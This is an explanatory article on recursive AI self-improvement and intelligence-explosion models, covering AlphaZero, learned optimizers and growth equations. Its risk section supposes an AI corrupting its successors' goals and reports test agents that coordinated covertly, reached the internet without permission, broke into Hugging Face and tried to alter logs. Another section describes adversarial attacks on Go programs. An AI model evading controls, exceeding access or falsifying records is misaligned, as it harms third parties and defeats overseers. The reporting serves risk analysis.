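Thorstad's second reason was bottlenecks, like the manufacturing and testing that could hold back Good's machine. The replies to this are less convincing. Large training runs can take three months or more, and although developers can keep improving a model without training a new one from the start, Chan and colleagues concede that nobody knows how far that will go. They also report mixed evidence on experiments. Existing data suggest that better software alone couldn't produce an explosion if testing an idea requires more and more compute as models get bigger, but it might if researchers can learn what works from small tests that use little compute.

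His third reason was physical limits. Transistors can't be smaller than atoms, and chips need energy and factories. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of programs that improve themselves, also examined limits on computation. Nobody disputes the limits, but they may be a long way off. Ord points out that a process that eventually levels off can still rise by many orders of magnitude first. A self-improvement loop that relies on better software can also run for some time on existing chips.

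Finally, Thorstad noted that exponentially more computing power has brought only linear gains in areas such as chess and weather forecasting. For chess, this is partly because the Elo rating scale is logarithmic. According to *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI*, returns do shrink at each level, from hardware to learning methods, but gains at different levels could multiply one another, and there are about thirty sublevels. A one-off improvement of 20% at each sublevel would make a combined gain of about 240-fold. Because that gain would happen only once, it answers the claim that self-improvement must be modest better than the claim that it must end.

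Thorstad's arguments are strong against the hypothesis he chose, which requires acceleration to continue for a long time, but weaker against a shorter intelligence explosion. If recursive self-improvement produced ten years of progress in one year and then stalled, that would be consistent with nearly everything he wrote, and it would still be one of the most dangerous events in history.

### Why speed matters for risk

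A September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues is the most prominent current statement of that danger. Its co-authors include Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Chan and colleagues think AI systems are on course to automate most AI research within a few years, and that an intelligence explosion might follow.

The simplest worry is lack of time. Suppose a government takes a year to notice a new threat, agree on a response and carry it out. If AI progress were ten times as fast as it is now, AI would advance in that year as much as it would in ten years at the present pace, and the response would deal with a system long out of date. AI can't speed up every defence equally. It might help to design viruses and vaccines at the same rate, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and inject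 them one at a time. Ord adds that bigger jumps between models would remove the chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful ones before much more powerful ones arrive.

Automated research could also let one bad system corrupt its successors. An AI that writes training data, code and tests for its successor has many opportunities to shape that successor's goals. If it has acquired goals its developers did not intend, it could pass them on, and the successor could do the same. People would ordinarily catch some of this, but automation leaves fewer of them checking the work, and those who remain gradually lose the expertise to judge it. The faster new generations are built, the more of them are affected before anyone investigates.

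No AI is known to have deliberately done this to its successors, but AI systems have recently gotten around the controls on them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI set about 1,200 agents to work on cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Chan and colleagues report that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of what they had done. If agents could do this during a test, it is reasonable to worry about agents that have legitimate access to the next model's training.

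Faster progress would also widen the gaps between rivals. If one company or country is six months ahead at the present pace, its rival can usually catch up or find a way to cope. But if the leader's progress became ten times as fast and the rival's did not, the lead would grow to five years within the next six months, measured at today's pace. Chan and colleagues fear that a modest military lead could become decisive this way, especially in cyberwarfare, and that a rival who saw this coming might attack first. The same advantage could let a company or a part of government escape the checks other institutions place on it.

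None of this is certain, even if the loop does speed up. AI could become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general, which would give some warning. Laboratory experiments and supply chains would still take time, AI could speed up safety research too, and rivals might copy the leader's methods quickly, as they have so far. But Chan and colleagues argue that governments can't wait to see what happens, because an intelligence explosion would be faster than ordinary lawmaking. They want companies to report how much of their AI research is automated, and governments to work out beforehand when and how they would slow it down.

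## 2016 to 2022: learning algorithms that train themselves

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1. It had learned at first from records of human games. AlphaGo Zero followed in October 2017 and used no human games. It started with random moves and became the strongest Go player in the world by playing against itself.

### How self-play works

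Go players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a neural network that takes a board position and gives a probability for each possible next move, along with an estimate of who will win. Before each move, a search program uses the network to look ahead. It runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows a line of play a little further than before, and it favours moves that have gone well so far or that the network recommends and the search has hardly tried. The training loop works like this:

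1. The program plays a game against itself, using the search to choose every move.
2. For each position, it records how often the search tried each move, and who won the game in the end.
3. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's choices, and its estimates closer to the real results.
4. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

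Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B only 5%. The search finds that B leads to good positions and uses 1,200 of its 1,600 simulations there. Training then raises the network's probability for B towards 75%. In later games, the search goes to B straight away and can use its simulations to explore the moves that follow.

This works only as long as the search chooses better moves than the network does alone. It still did at the end of the longest training run, when the network's Elo rating was 3,055 without the search and 5,185 with it.

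### Results

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0. A second run used a larger network and lasted 40 days. The resulting version won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

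Silver and his colleagues also trained the same kind of network on human games. It was better at predicting professionals' moves, but within a day the self-taught program was beating it.

AlphaZero, announced two months later, applied nearly the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. According to Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, its chess training took nine hours. That was fast only because 5,000 of Google's AI chips were playing the practice games, 44 million of them, and 64 more were training the network. One chip would have needed about five years to play the games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, published the final results:

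| Game | Training time | Time to overtake an earlier program | Final match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 2 hours (Elmo) | Won 91.2% of games against Elmo |
| Go | 13 days | 30 hours (the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol) | Won 61% of games against AlphaGo Zero |

According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on this kind of learning, AlphaZero was the first to show that one game program could be both general and strong. DeepMind's next system, MuZero, also learned to predict the consequences of its moves instead of being given the rules.

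### Why the rating curve flattened

AlphaZero's chess rating rose steeply for four hours, until it passed Stockfish's, and then levelled off. In the 2017 match, after nine hours of training, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish and drew 72, a lead of only about 100 Elo points. Strong chess players draw most of their games, which keeps their ratings close together. In Go, AlphaGo Zero overtook a program rated 3,739 after 36 hours of training. The 40-day run, which was about 27 times as long and used a larger network, reached a rating roughly 1,450 points above that program's.

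*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) summarises later work on the simpler board games Hex, Connect Four and Pentago. In these experiments, Elo rating rose with the logarithm of training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute added about the same number of points. On a fixed set of chips, a program would gain about as much between day 1 and day 10 as between day 10 and day 100.

Part of this is an effect of the logarithmic Elo scale. But playing strength itself grew only as a power of compute, which on a fixed set of chips means it grew more slowly than exponentially over time. The loop's generation time never got shorter, because a strong network takes as long to evaluate a position as a weak one of the same size. AlphaZero therefore produced practice games at much the same rate throughout. In Solomonoff's model, by contrast, every improvement made the next one arrive sooner.

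Improvement at a game also stops once play is perfect. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that ratings in Connect Four and Pentago followed the logarithmic trend up to perfect play and then stopped rising. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) reports that a program can reach perfect play in Hex on a 9 × 9 board in just under three hours on one graphics card.

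### Why the loop stopped at the game

Self-play worked so well in Go because the rules determine exactly who won. The program could play millions of games and score each one correctly, with very little computation and no human judge. The search could also use the rules to work out the board position after any sequence of moves. Few other activities have either advantage. Training language models on mathematics and programming problems also depends on automatic scoring.

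The loop also did not change its own training method. People chose the size and shape of the network, the number of simulations, the formula that measured the network's errors, and how large the weight updates were at each stage of training. When Silver and his colleagues trained different network designs on the same set of games, switching from AlphaGo's older design to a newer one added over 600 Elo points, and merging AlphaGo's two separate networks into one added about 600 more. Self-play could not have produced either improvement, because it could change only the weights.

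People kept finding improvements of this kind. KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu released in 2019, learns through self-play much as AlphaZero did, but Wu's changes to the method made it far more efficient to train than ELF OpenGo, an earlier open-source program. One change was to have the network also predict which player would own each point on the board at the end of the game.

### How to beat a superhuman Go program

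KataGo is much stronger than any human player, but a program that loses to human amateurs can beat it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program specifically to beat KataGo. It practised against a fixed copy of KataGo rather than against itself, and could look up how KataGo's network would respond to any position. With about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at a superhuman level.

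The attacking program wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method by studying the games. Without help from a computer, he beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of their games. He also won when he gave it a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone.

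More computing time helped KataGo, but the opponent still won 72% of games when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move, which would take over an hour a move on a good home computer.

KataGo's developers then began some of its practice games from positions containing such rings, and the original attack stopped working. After more training, the opponent won 47% of its games against the repaired program. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo learned to defend against it. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defended program's compute, still won 81% of its games when KataGo used a moderate amount of search. Replacing KataGo's network with a very different design didn't help either.

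Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against itself may rarely reach positions that both sides misjudge. The rules of Go correctly determined the result of every game KataGo played in training, but KataGo got no such feedback on games it never played. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Still, the result is a warning about any loop in which each AI system is tested mainly against its predecessor, because the two may share a weakness that this testing doesn't reveal.

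### Searching for better network designs

Other researchers automated some of the choices that AlphaZero's designers had made by hand. In neural architecture search, a program looks for a good network design. *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) used one neural network, the controller, to write descriptions of others. The system built and trained each network described, then measured its accuracy on examples it had not trained on. That accuracy was the controller's reward, so the controller gradually learned to propose better designs.

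On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs to be sorted into ten categories, the best design had an error rate of 3.65%. It misclassified about nine fewer of the 10,000 test photographs than the previous best network of a similar kind, an improvement of 0.09 percentage points, and ran 1.05 times as fast. The search did better on language, where it found a component that cut perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, from 66 to 62.4.

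The search took 800 graphics processors two weeks, according to *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of a thousand papers in the field this work revived. That is about 31 years on one processor. Most of that time went to training the candidates, and researchers soon reduced it by letting candidates share weights instead of training each one from scratch.

The networks found by the search could classify photographs or predict words, but they couldn't design other networks, so finding a better one didn't improve the next search.

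### Learned optimizers

The optimizer, the rule that updates a network's weights, is a more promising target for a self-improvement loop because every network needs one. In the one-weight example, subtracting one tenth of the gradient each time brought *w* gradually closer to the right answer, 3. Subtracting one eighth would have taken it there in one step, and a program could discover that from experience with similar problems. But the one-eighth rule suits only those problems. If *x* is 4 and *y* should be 12, the right answer is still 3, but subtracting one eighth of the gradient takes *w* from 1 to 9, and the next step takes it even further away.

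Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, replaced the hand-designed update formula with a small neural network that decides how to change each weight. They trained it to make other networks learn quickly. The trained optimizer beat standard ones on the kinds of task it had trained on, and also did well on new tasks with a similar structure. Learned optimizers remained unreliable on more varied problems. To address this, *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) trained one on a large and diverse set of tasks, then used it to train a new optimizer from scratch, much as a compiler can compile its own source code.

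Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) removed the hand-designed optimizer altogether in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*. They started with ten learned optimizers whose weights were random, and had them train one another. About every three hours, the system compared two of them on 100 tasks and kept the better one, along with the optimizer that had been training it. Sometimes it switched to a different trainer.

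For the first few days the optimizers learned slowly or not at all, because none of them could yet train anything well. As they improved, they became better trainers, and progress sped up. They caught up with Adam, a widely used hand-designed optimizer, in a comparison where Adam used the same settings for every task. Eventually they beat Adam even when people tuned its step size separately for each task.

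This is recursive self-improvement in a narrow area. Training an optimizer is an optimization problem, so an optimizer that gets better at such problems also gets better at training its successor. Metz and colleagues cite Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis and the Gödel machine as forerunners, but their system relied on tests rather than proofs.

The experiment also took a lot of computation, running for ten days on a cluster with 500,000 processor cores, or 120 million core-hours. The optimizers' win over tuned Adam was on tasks they had trained on. People had chosen those tasks, the structure of the optimizers and the procedure for comparing them. The loop's potential gains were also limited, because a better optimizer reaches a good result in fewer steps but doesn't reduce the computation in each step.

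### AutoML-Zero and its successors

*AutoML-Zero* (2020) gave the search much more freedom. It started with empty programs and evolved them through random changes, testing them on simple learning tasks. Although almost all possible programs are useless, the search rediscovered neural networks trained by gradient descent, the method in the one-weight example. When the search started from an existing algorithm instead, it adapted that algorithm to the task. If networks tended to memorise their training data, it produced something like dropout, a standard remedy that switches off random parts of a network during training. If learning had to be fast, it made the steps smaller as training went on.

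People had already invented all of these techniques. Rediscovering them from nothing is impressive and suggests that such searches can find good ideas, but it gave researchers no better tools than they had before.

Later systems have improved on known methods. Researchers at DeepMind (Oh, Kemaev et al., 2025) used a neural network as the learning rule for hundreds of agents playing different video games, and adjusted the network to make the agents learn better. The resulting rule, DiscoRL, matched or beat the best existing methods on several benchmarks, including games it had not been trained on. It improved as the researchers trained it on more games.

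Some evolutionary searches, such as DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, use language models to make more sensible changes than random ones. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) used a language model to evolve complete learning rules, and ruled out several standard techniques so that the search would find something new. The best rules were competitive with established algorithms.

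### One part of the job

Each of these loops improved one component of an AI system, using an objective and a range of options set by people. AlphaZero could change its weights, but only within a fixed network design. Architecture search could change the design, but people still chose the photographs and the measure of success. Eurisko, decades earlier, could rewrite more of itself than any of these systems.

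This limits how much a better component can help with the rest of the work. If choosing network designs takes up a tenth of a research team's time, a perfect automatic designer would make the team only about 11% faster. People would still have to pick the problems, collect the data, fix the bugs and judge the results, because none of the systems could do those jobs.

A better optimizer could in principle do more, since it would improve every later training run. But it would have to work reliably on new problems and save more compute than the search for it used, and early learned optimizers had trouble with both. In March 2026, Sygkounas and colleagues wrote that the update rules in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that produced AlphaZero, were still typically designed by hand. DiscoRL is the best evidence that this could change, but its designers had to choose the games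 it learned from.

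## 2017 to 2026: the feedback loop in equations

The learning systems of 2016 to 2022 each automated one part of AI research. Economists and AI forecasters have also tried to calculate what would happen if AI did most or all of the work. They usually start from an equation that the American economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how researchers produce ideas. For AI software, it is

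d*A*/d*t* = δ *L*^λ *A*^(1−β)

*A* is the quality of the software, usually measured by its efficiency. If *A* doubles, the same performance takes half the compute. *L* is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and the left-hand side is how fast *A* is rising.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. With λ = 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them do the same work or wait for one another. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. With β = 0.4 and a fixed number of researchers, the percentage growth rate of *A* falls by about a quarter each time *A* doubles. *A* keeps growing, but at a falling percentage rate unless the workforce grows.

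In 2020, Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues showed how common this is. Chan and colleagues cite their finding that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed much more research to keep improving at the same rate. The 18-fold rise in the number of chip researchers since the early 1970s comes from the same study. But chips also show that harder ideas need not stop rapid progress. Over roughly four decades, research effort doubled about four times and chip density doubled about twenty times, so each doubling of effort bought about five doublings of density. (Bloom and his colleagues measured effort by spending, which includes equipment, so extra researchers alone would have bought less.)

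When progress is steady, this ratio equals λ/β. It is the returns to research effort, *r*, and much of the debate about an intelligence explosion concerns the value of *r* for AI software.

### When AI supplies the researchers

A company that can run a million AI researchers on its computers can run two million after making the software twice as efficient. If AI can do everything a human researcher does, *L* is therefore the available compute, *C*, multiplied by *A*. Substituting *CA* for *L* gives

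d*A*/d*t* = δ *C*^λ *A*^(1+λ−β)

Modellers usually hold *C* fixed because new chips and factories take years to build. The percentage growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Each time *A* doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and the greater difficulty of finding new ideas divides it by 2^β. Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β, that is, if *r* = λ/β is greater than 1.

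Ord uses the letter *r* for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. If we call that exponent *p* and keep *r* for the ratio λ/β, both exceed 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, but their values differ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, *r* is 1.5 and *p* is 1.2.

With those values, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. If the first takes 4 months, infinitely many doublings take 4 ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 31 months. If you swap the two values, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last.

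| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 (*r* = 1.5) | λ = β (*r* = 1) | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 (*r* = 0.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 5th doubling | 2.3 months | 4 months | 7 months |
| 10th doubling | 1.1 months | 4 months | 14 months |
| Time for all ten (a thousandfold gain) | 23 months | 40 months | 81 months |

The simplified version of Solomonoff's model is the case where λ is 1 and β is 0, so each doubling takes half as long as the last.

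The value of *r* determines whether progress speeds up, and the difference between λ and β determines how quickly. With λ = 0.9 and β = 0.6, *r* is still 1.5, but the model reaches infinity after about 21 months instead of 31.

### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, estimated *r* from the history of three subfields. They compared the number of published papers, a stand-in for research effort, with how fast software had become more efficient. The central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. For language models, the estimate was 1.89, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision it was 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09), and for reinforcement learning the interval ran from 0.38 to 2.71. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency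 vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also lists an earlier estimate of 0.83 for chess programs.

Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency, Chan and colleagues calculated that progress would be ten times as fast as now about 17 months after full automation.

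The evidence supports the direction of this result better than the date. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although duplicated work should make it less than twice as fast. With λ = 1 and the same *r*, the tenfold speedup would take about 23 months. The calculation also stops less than two months before the model reaches infinity, close to the point where the model must fail.

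Ho and Whitfill also point out that counting papers on language misses some of the research effort, since language models use "residual connections", a technique inspired by work in computer vision. They tried measuring effort by OpenAI's staff and compute instead. Between 2022 and 2025, its compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, its staff about 2.3-fold, and software efficiency about threefold. If compute counts for two thirds of the effort, *r* is about 0.96, just below the threshold.

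Chan and colleagues add that all this history comes from years when compute was growing quickly. Some software improvements work well only in large models, so *r* might be lower if compute stopped growing. But most estimates leave out gains from better scaffolds and from training after the initial stage, and including these would raise *r*.

Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could hold back the loop: diminishing returns, limited compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a long time. *r* accounts only for diminishing returns, so the other three could hold back the loop even if *r* is above 1.

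### Compute for experiments

Testing an idea for a better AI usually means training a model, which takes chips. If the number of AI researchers grows a hundredfold and the number of chips doesn't, many researchers may have nothing to run experiments on. They could make up for this by choosing better experiments or learning more from each one. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how well one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, extra thinking can largely make up for a shortage of chips, but if it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits progress.

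Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what a software-only explosion requires in each case:

| σ | Condition for an explosion with fixed compute |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ is greater than β |
| Exactly 1 | λ times labour's share of the research effort is greater than β |
| Below 1 | β is negative, so ideas get easier to find |

The last condition is implausible, because human researchers alone would then already be enough for an explosion.

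To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected figures on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies shifted their spending towards it. This suggests that compute and labor can replace each other, and Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58.

They then measured compute as the number of experiments the company could afford at the scale of its latest training run. These experiments became more expensive relative to salaries, because the models grew faster than chip prices fell. With this measure, the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative σ makes no economic sense, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that adding researchers without adding large experiments produces no extra progress.

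More efficient software wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose a company can afford three experiments at the scale of its best model, and its software then becomes twice as efficient. It can repeat the old experiments with half the compute. But it can also train a new model with twice as much effective compute, and it can still afford only three experiments at the new scale.

The answer therefore depends on whether experiments must grow along with the largest models. Neither estimate of σ deserves much weight on its own. Whitfill and Wu assumed, based on one report about OpenAI, that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments in 2024 and 10% for final training runs.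 Calculating the price of compute differently also lowered the first estimate of σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold.

If σ is exactly 1, compute still accounts for a large share of progress. Ho and Whitfill put that share at about two thirds, so their estimates of *r* have to be multiplied by one third. That gives about 0.4 to 0.6, and the loop slows down.

A σ below 1 rules out an explosion that keeps accelerating, but not a large speedup. According to *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an article from the research group Forethought, a σ of about 0.83 would let an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers raise the pace of software progress about 30-fold. The pace would then fall as ideas got harder to find, but by then the world could have had many years' worth of progress.

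Small experiments already help researchers predict how large models will behave, but some improvements appear only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that methods for initial training have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In the extreme case, an improvement helps only if there is enough compute to use it. If compute is 100, raising software quality from 10 to 100 would make the AI ten times as capable, but raising it further would do nothing until the company bought more chips. Researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to have more compute, so the pattern might change if compute stopped growing.

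Training data could be a bottleneck too. Chan and colleagues note that after 2028, internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. AI research can partly avoid this because an AI can test a change to a program and learn from the result. Biology is harder because its experiments are slower and more expensive.

### Tasks that AI can't do yet

If AI can do only part of a research job, people become the bottleneck. In 2017, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled this by treating work as many tasks that all have to be done, some by machines and the rest by people.

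Suppose a research project has 100 tasks that each take a person one day. If AI does 90 of them instantly, the project takes 10 days. Making the AI a thousand times more efficient doesn't shorten the project, because the 10 days are all human work. If AI learns to do 99 tasks, the project takes one day. This is an example of the Baumol effect, in which the parts of a job that improve slowly end up accounting for most of its cost. Tadepalli explains that this is why Aghion and his co-authors emphasised full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

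In the simpler models, which have no task list, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli notes that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, how much research a given amount of compute produces on those tasks.

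Efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans become the bottleneck, as in the 100-task project. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks, and the company runs out of AI labour. But AI never has to automate every task. If it halved the remaining human work every few months, the limit that human work puts on the speed of research would double just as often.

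Tadepalli calculated a separate *r* for each kind of progress. For efficiency, he compared growth of about 2.5-fold a year with growth in research staff of about 2.4-fold a year, which gives an *r* of 1.07. For capability, he used METR's time horizons, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. From the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests, he estimated that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. He attributed a little under half of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to more compute, and arrived at an *r* of 3.45.

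Both figures are above 1, but the uncertainty is large. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible ranges, and 49% of them led to an explosion. Efficiency alone was too low in 37%, capability alone in 7%, and both in the other 7%. Tadepalli points out that the 49% is not a probability, because it depends on ranges that he chose. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and for training. The finding that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck is more robust, because efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of the draws.

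The capability figure is harder to trust. It assumes that an AI can do every task up to a given length and none beyond it, but a short task, such as deciding which of two ideas to pursue, may be harder to automate than a long one. Tadepalli thinks the most useful thing to measure is how quickly efficiency is improving in the leading models. Knowing that alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs.

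### Generation time

Ho and Whitfill argue that Jones's equation fails in extreme cases. Even an unlimited number of Radfords could not make infinite software progress in five minutes, because experiments take time and some discoveries have to come before others. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concluded that the months needed to train each new model would slow progress, but that there were plausible ways around this.

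Ord shows how much these delays matter. Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every gain fed back into research at once, but AI companies improve their systems in rounds. Suppose *A* starts at 1 and each round adds *A*². The first five rounds take it to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. *A* grows extraordinarily fast but is finite after any number of rounds. The continuous version of the same rule reaches infinity by the end of the first round, when the round-by-round version has reached only 2.

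If the generation time (the time one round takes) has a minimum, only a limited number of rounds can fit before any given date, so no growth rule can reach infinity by then. Ord proved that a singularity requires generation times that shrink fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time, and gains that, however small, add up to an unlimited total.

The roboticist Hans Moravec had found the borderline for the generation times in 1999 and 2003, when he worked on models in which each generation of machines designs the next. Suppose the first generation takes two years to design its successor:

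| Speed of generation *n*, compared with the first | Time for 10 generations | Time for 1,000 generations | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 20 years | 2,000 years | No limit |
| *n* times as fast | 5.9 years | 15 years | No limit |
| *n*² times as fast | 3.1 years | 3.3 years | 3.3 years |

If the *n*th generation is *n* times as fast as the first, so that the hundredth is a hundred times as fast, the loop keeps speeding up but never reaches infinity. Moravec's condition is that speed must grow slightly faster than this to reach infinity. The precise threshold is a speedup of *n* × log *n* × log log *n* and so on, and *n*^1.01 passes it.

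However, a process can pass the threshold and still be slow. With a speedup of *n*^1.01, it takes about 200 years to reach infinity. A process that never reaches infinity can transform the world much sooner, as the example of adding *A*² shows.

Ord therefore distinguishes singular growth, which reaches infinity on a definite date, from super-exponential growth, which eventually overtakes every exponential but may stay finite. In Jones's equation, super-exponential growth is always singular, because any exponent above 1 leads to infinity. Other continuous equations can produce super-exponential growth that stays finite. If *A* rises at a rate proportional to *A* × log *A*, it grows doubly exponentially, the curve Kurzweil preferred. Ord suggests that the log factor might arise because each of *A* researchers is a little more productive when there are more colleagues to learn from. Only a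 narrow range of continuous models gives finite super-exponential growth, but it becomes the default once rounds take time, because generation times are very unlikely to shrink to zero.

This also affects the forecast of a tenfold speedup within 17 months, in which the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, far less time than a large training run. The forecast could hold only if most of the late gains came from changes that don't need a new training run, such as running existing models more cheaply.

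### Phases and ceilings

Ord expects that an explosion would go through several phases. At first, people do the research and progress is exponential. As AI takes over, the generation time falls from human towards machine timescales, and growth is super-exponential. Then the generation time reaches a minimum, and progress is exponential again, but much faster. Finally, *A* approaches a ceiling and progress slows.

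Suppose each round doubles *A*, the first takes 6 months, and each later round is 20% shorter until it reaches a minimum of one month. Without the minimum, *A* would become infinite after 30 months. With it, the first eight rounds take 25 months and raise *A* 256-fold. From then on *A* doubles about every month, so it grows roughly 4,000-fold a year, compared with fourfold a year at the original pace. At month 30, when *A* would be infinite without the minimum, it is about 8,000 times its starting value.

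The curve flattens at whichever limit comes first. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. The best possible silicon chip may fall well short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network well short of other designs. Training data might not cover some skills. An intelligence explosion could also stall much earlier because of weaknesses in the AI that started it. Ord argues that people often imagine the process ending in a nearly all-knowing machine, when it might stop far below that.

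He also warns that a measure can go to infinity without much happening in the world. Suppose an AI makes one mistake every hundred hours, then one every thousand, and finally none. The average time between its mistakes has become infinite, but its reliability has only risen to 100%. METR's time horizon can go to infinity in the same way. An AI with an infinite time horizon would do the kinds of task in the test perfectly, but might still lack creativity or the ability to learn quickly from a few examples.

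You can't tell from a few years of data whether a loop will reach a singularity, because that depends on how the process behaves at every higher level of capability. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, but notes that a large enough speedup could be dangerous even if the shape of the curve doesn't change.

### Several loops at once

Besides improving software, AI could help design chips, and better models earn money that pays for more chips and data. In 2026, Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek worked out when a network of such feedback loops speeds up, which can happen even if no single loop would speed up alone. Cunningham and colleagues explain the method, which starts with a table of how strongly each input affects the growth of the others.

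For example, suppose that 1% better software raises the rate of software improvement by 0.6% and the rate of hardware improvement by 0.5%, while 1% better hardware raises the rate of hardware improvement by 0.6% and the rate of software improvement by 0.5%. Either one alone would slow down, because the rate of improvement has to rise by more than 1% for each 1% gain to keep accelerating. But if both are 1% better, each improves 1.1% faster, so the combination accelerates. For larger tables of these effects, acceleration requires the matrix's dominant eigenvalue to be greater than 1. In this example it is 1.1.

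Chan and colleagues report that in this model, fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could lead to an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate, but the hardware part of the network would work much more slowly because it depends on factories.

Progress could also come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI will probably help with some parts of the work much more than with others. A program that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed can be made at most twice as fast. Gains may also be confined to things that are easy to check, such as software and mathematics. The loop could then accelerate for a while without much effect on the rest of the economy.

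Cunningham and his colleagues also tried to work out how close the software loop is to sustaining its own acceleration. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Their reasoning goes round the loop once:

1. Software efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year, so 1% more effort brings about 1% more efficiency.
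2. On past data, 1% more effective compute adds about 0.065 points to the index.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by at least another 1%.
4. So each point on the index must raise research effort by about 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. By this reasoning, Anthropic would have passed the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

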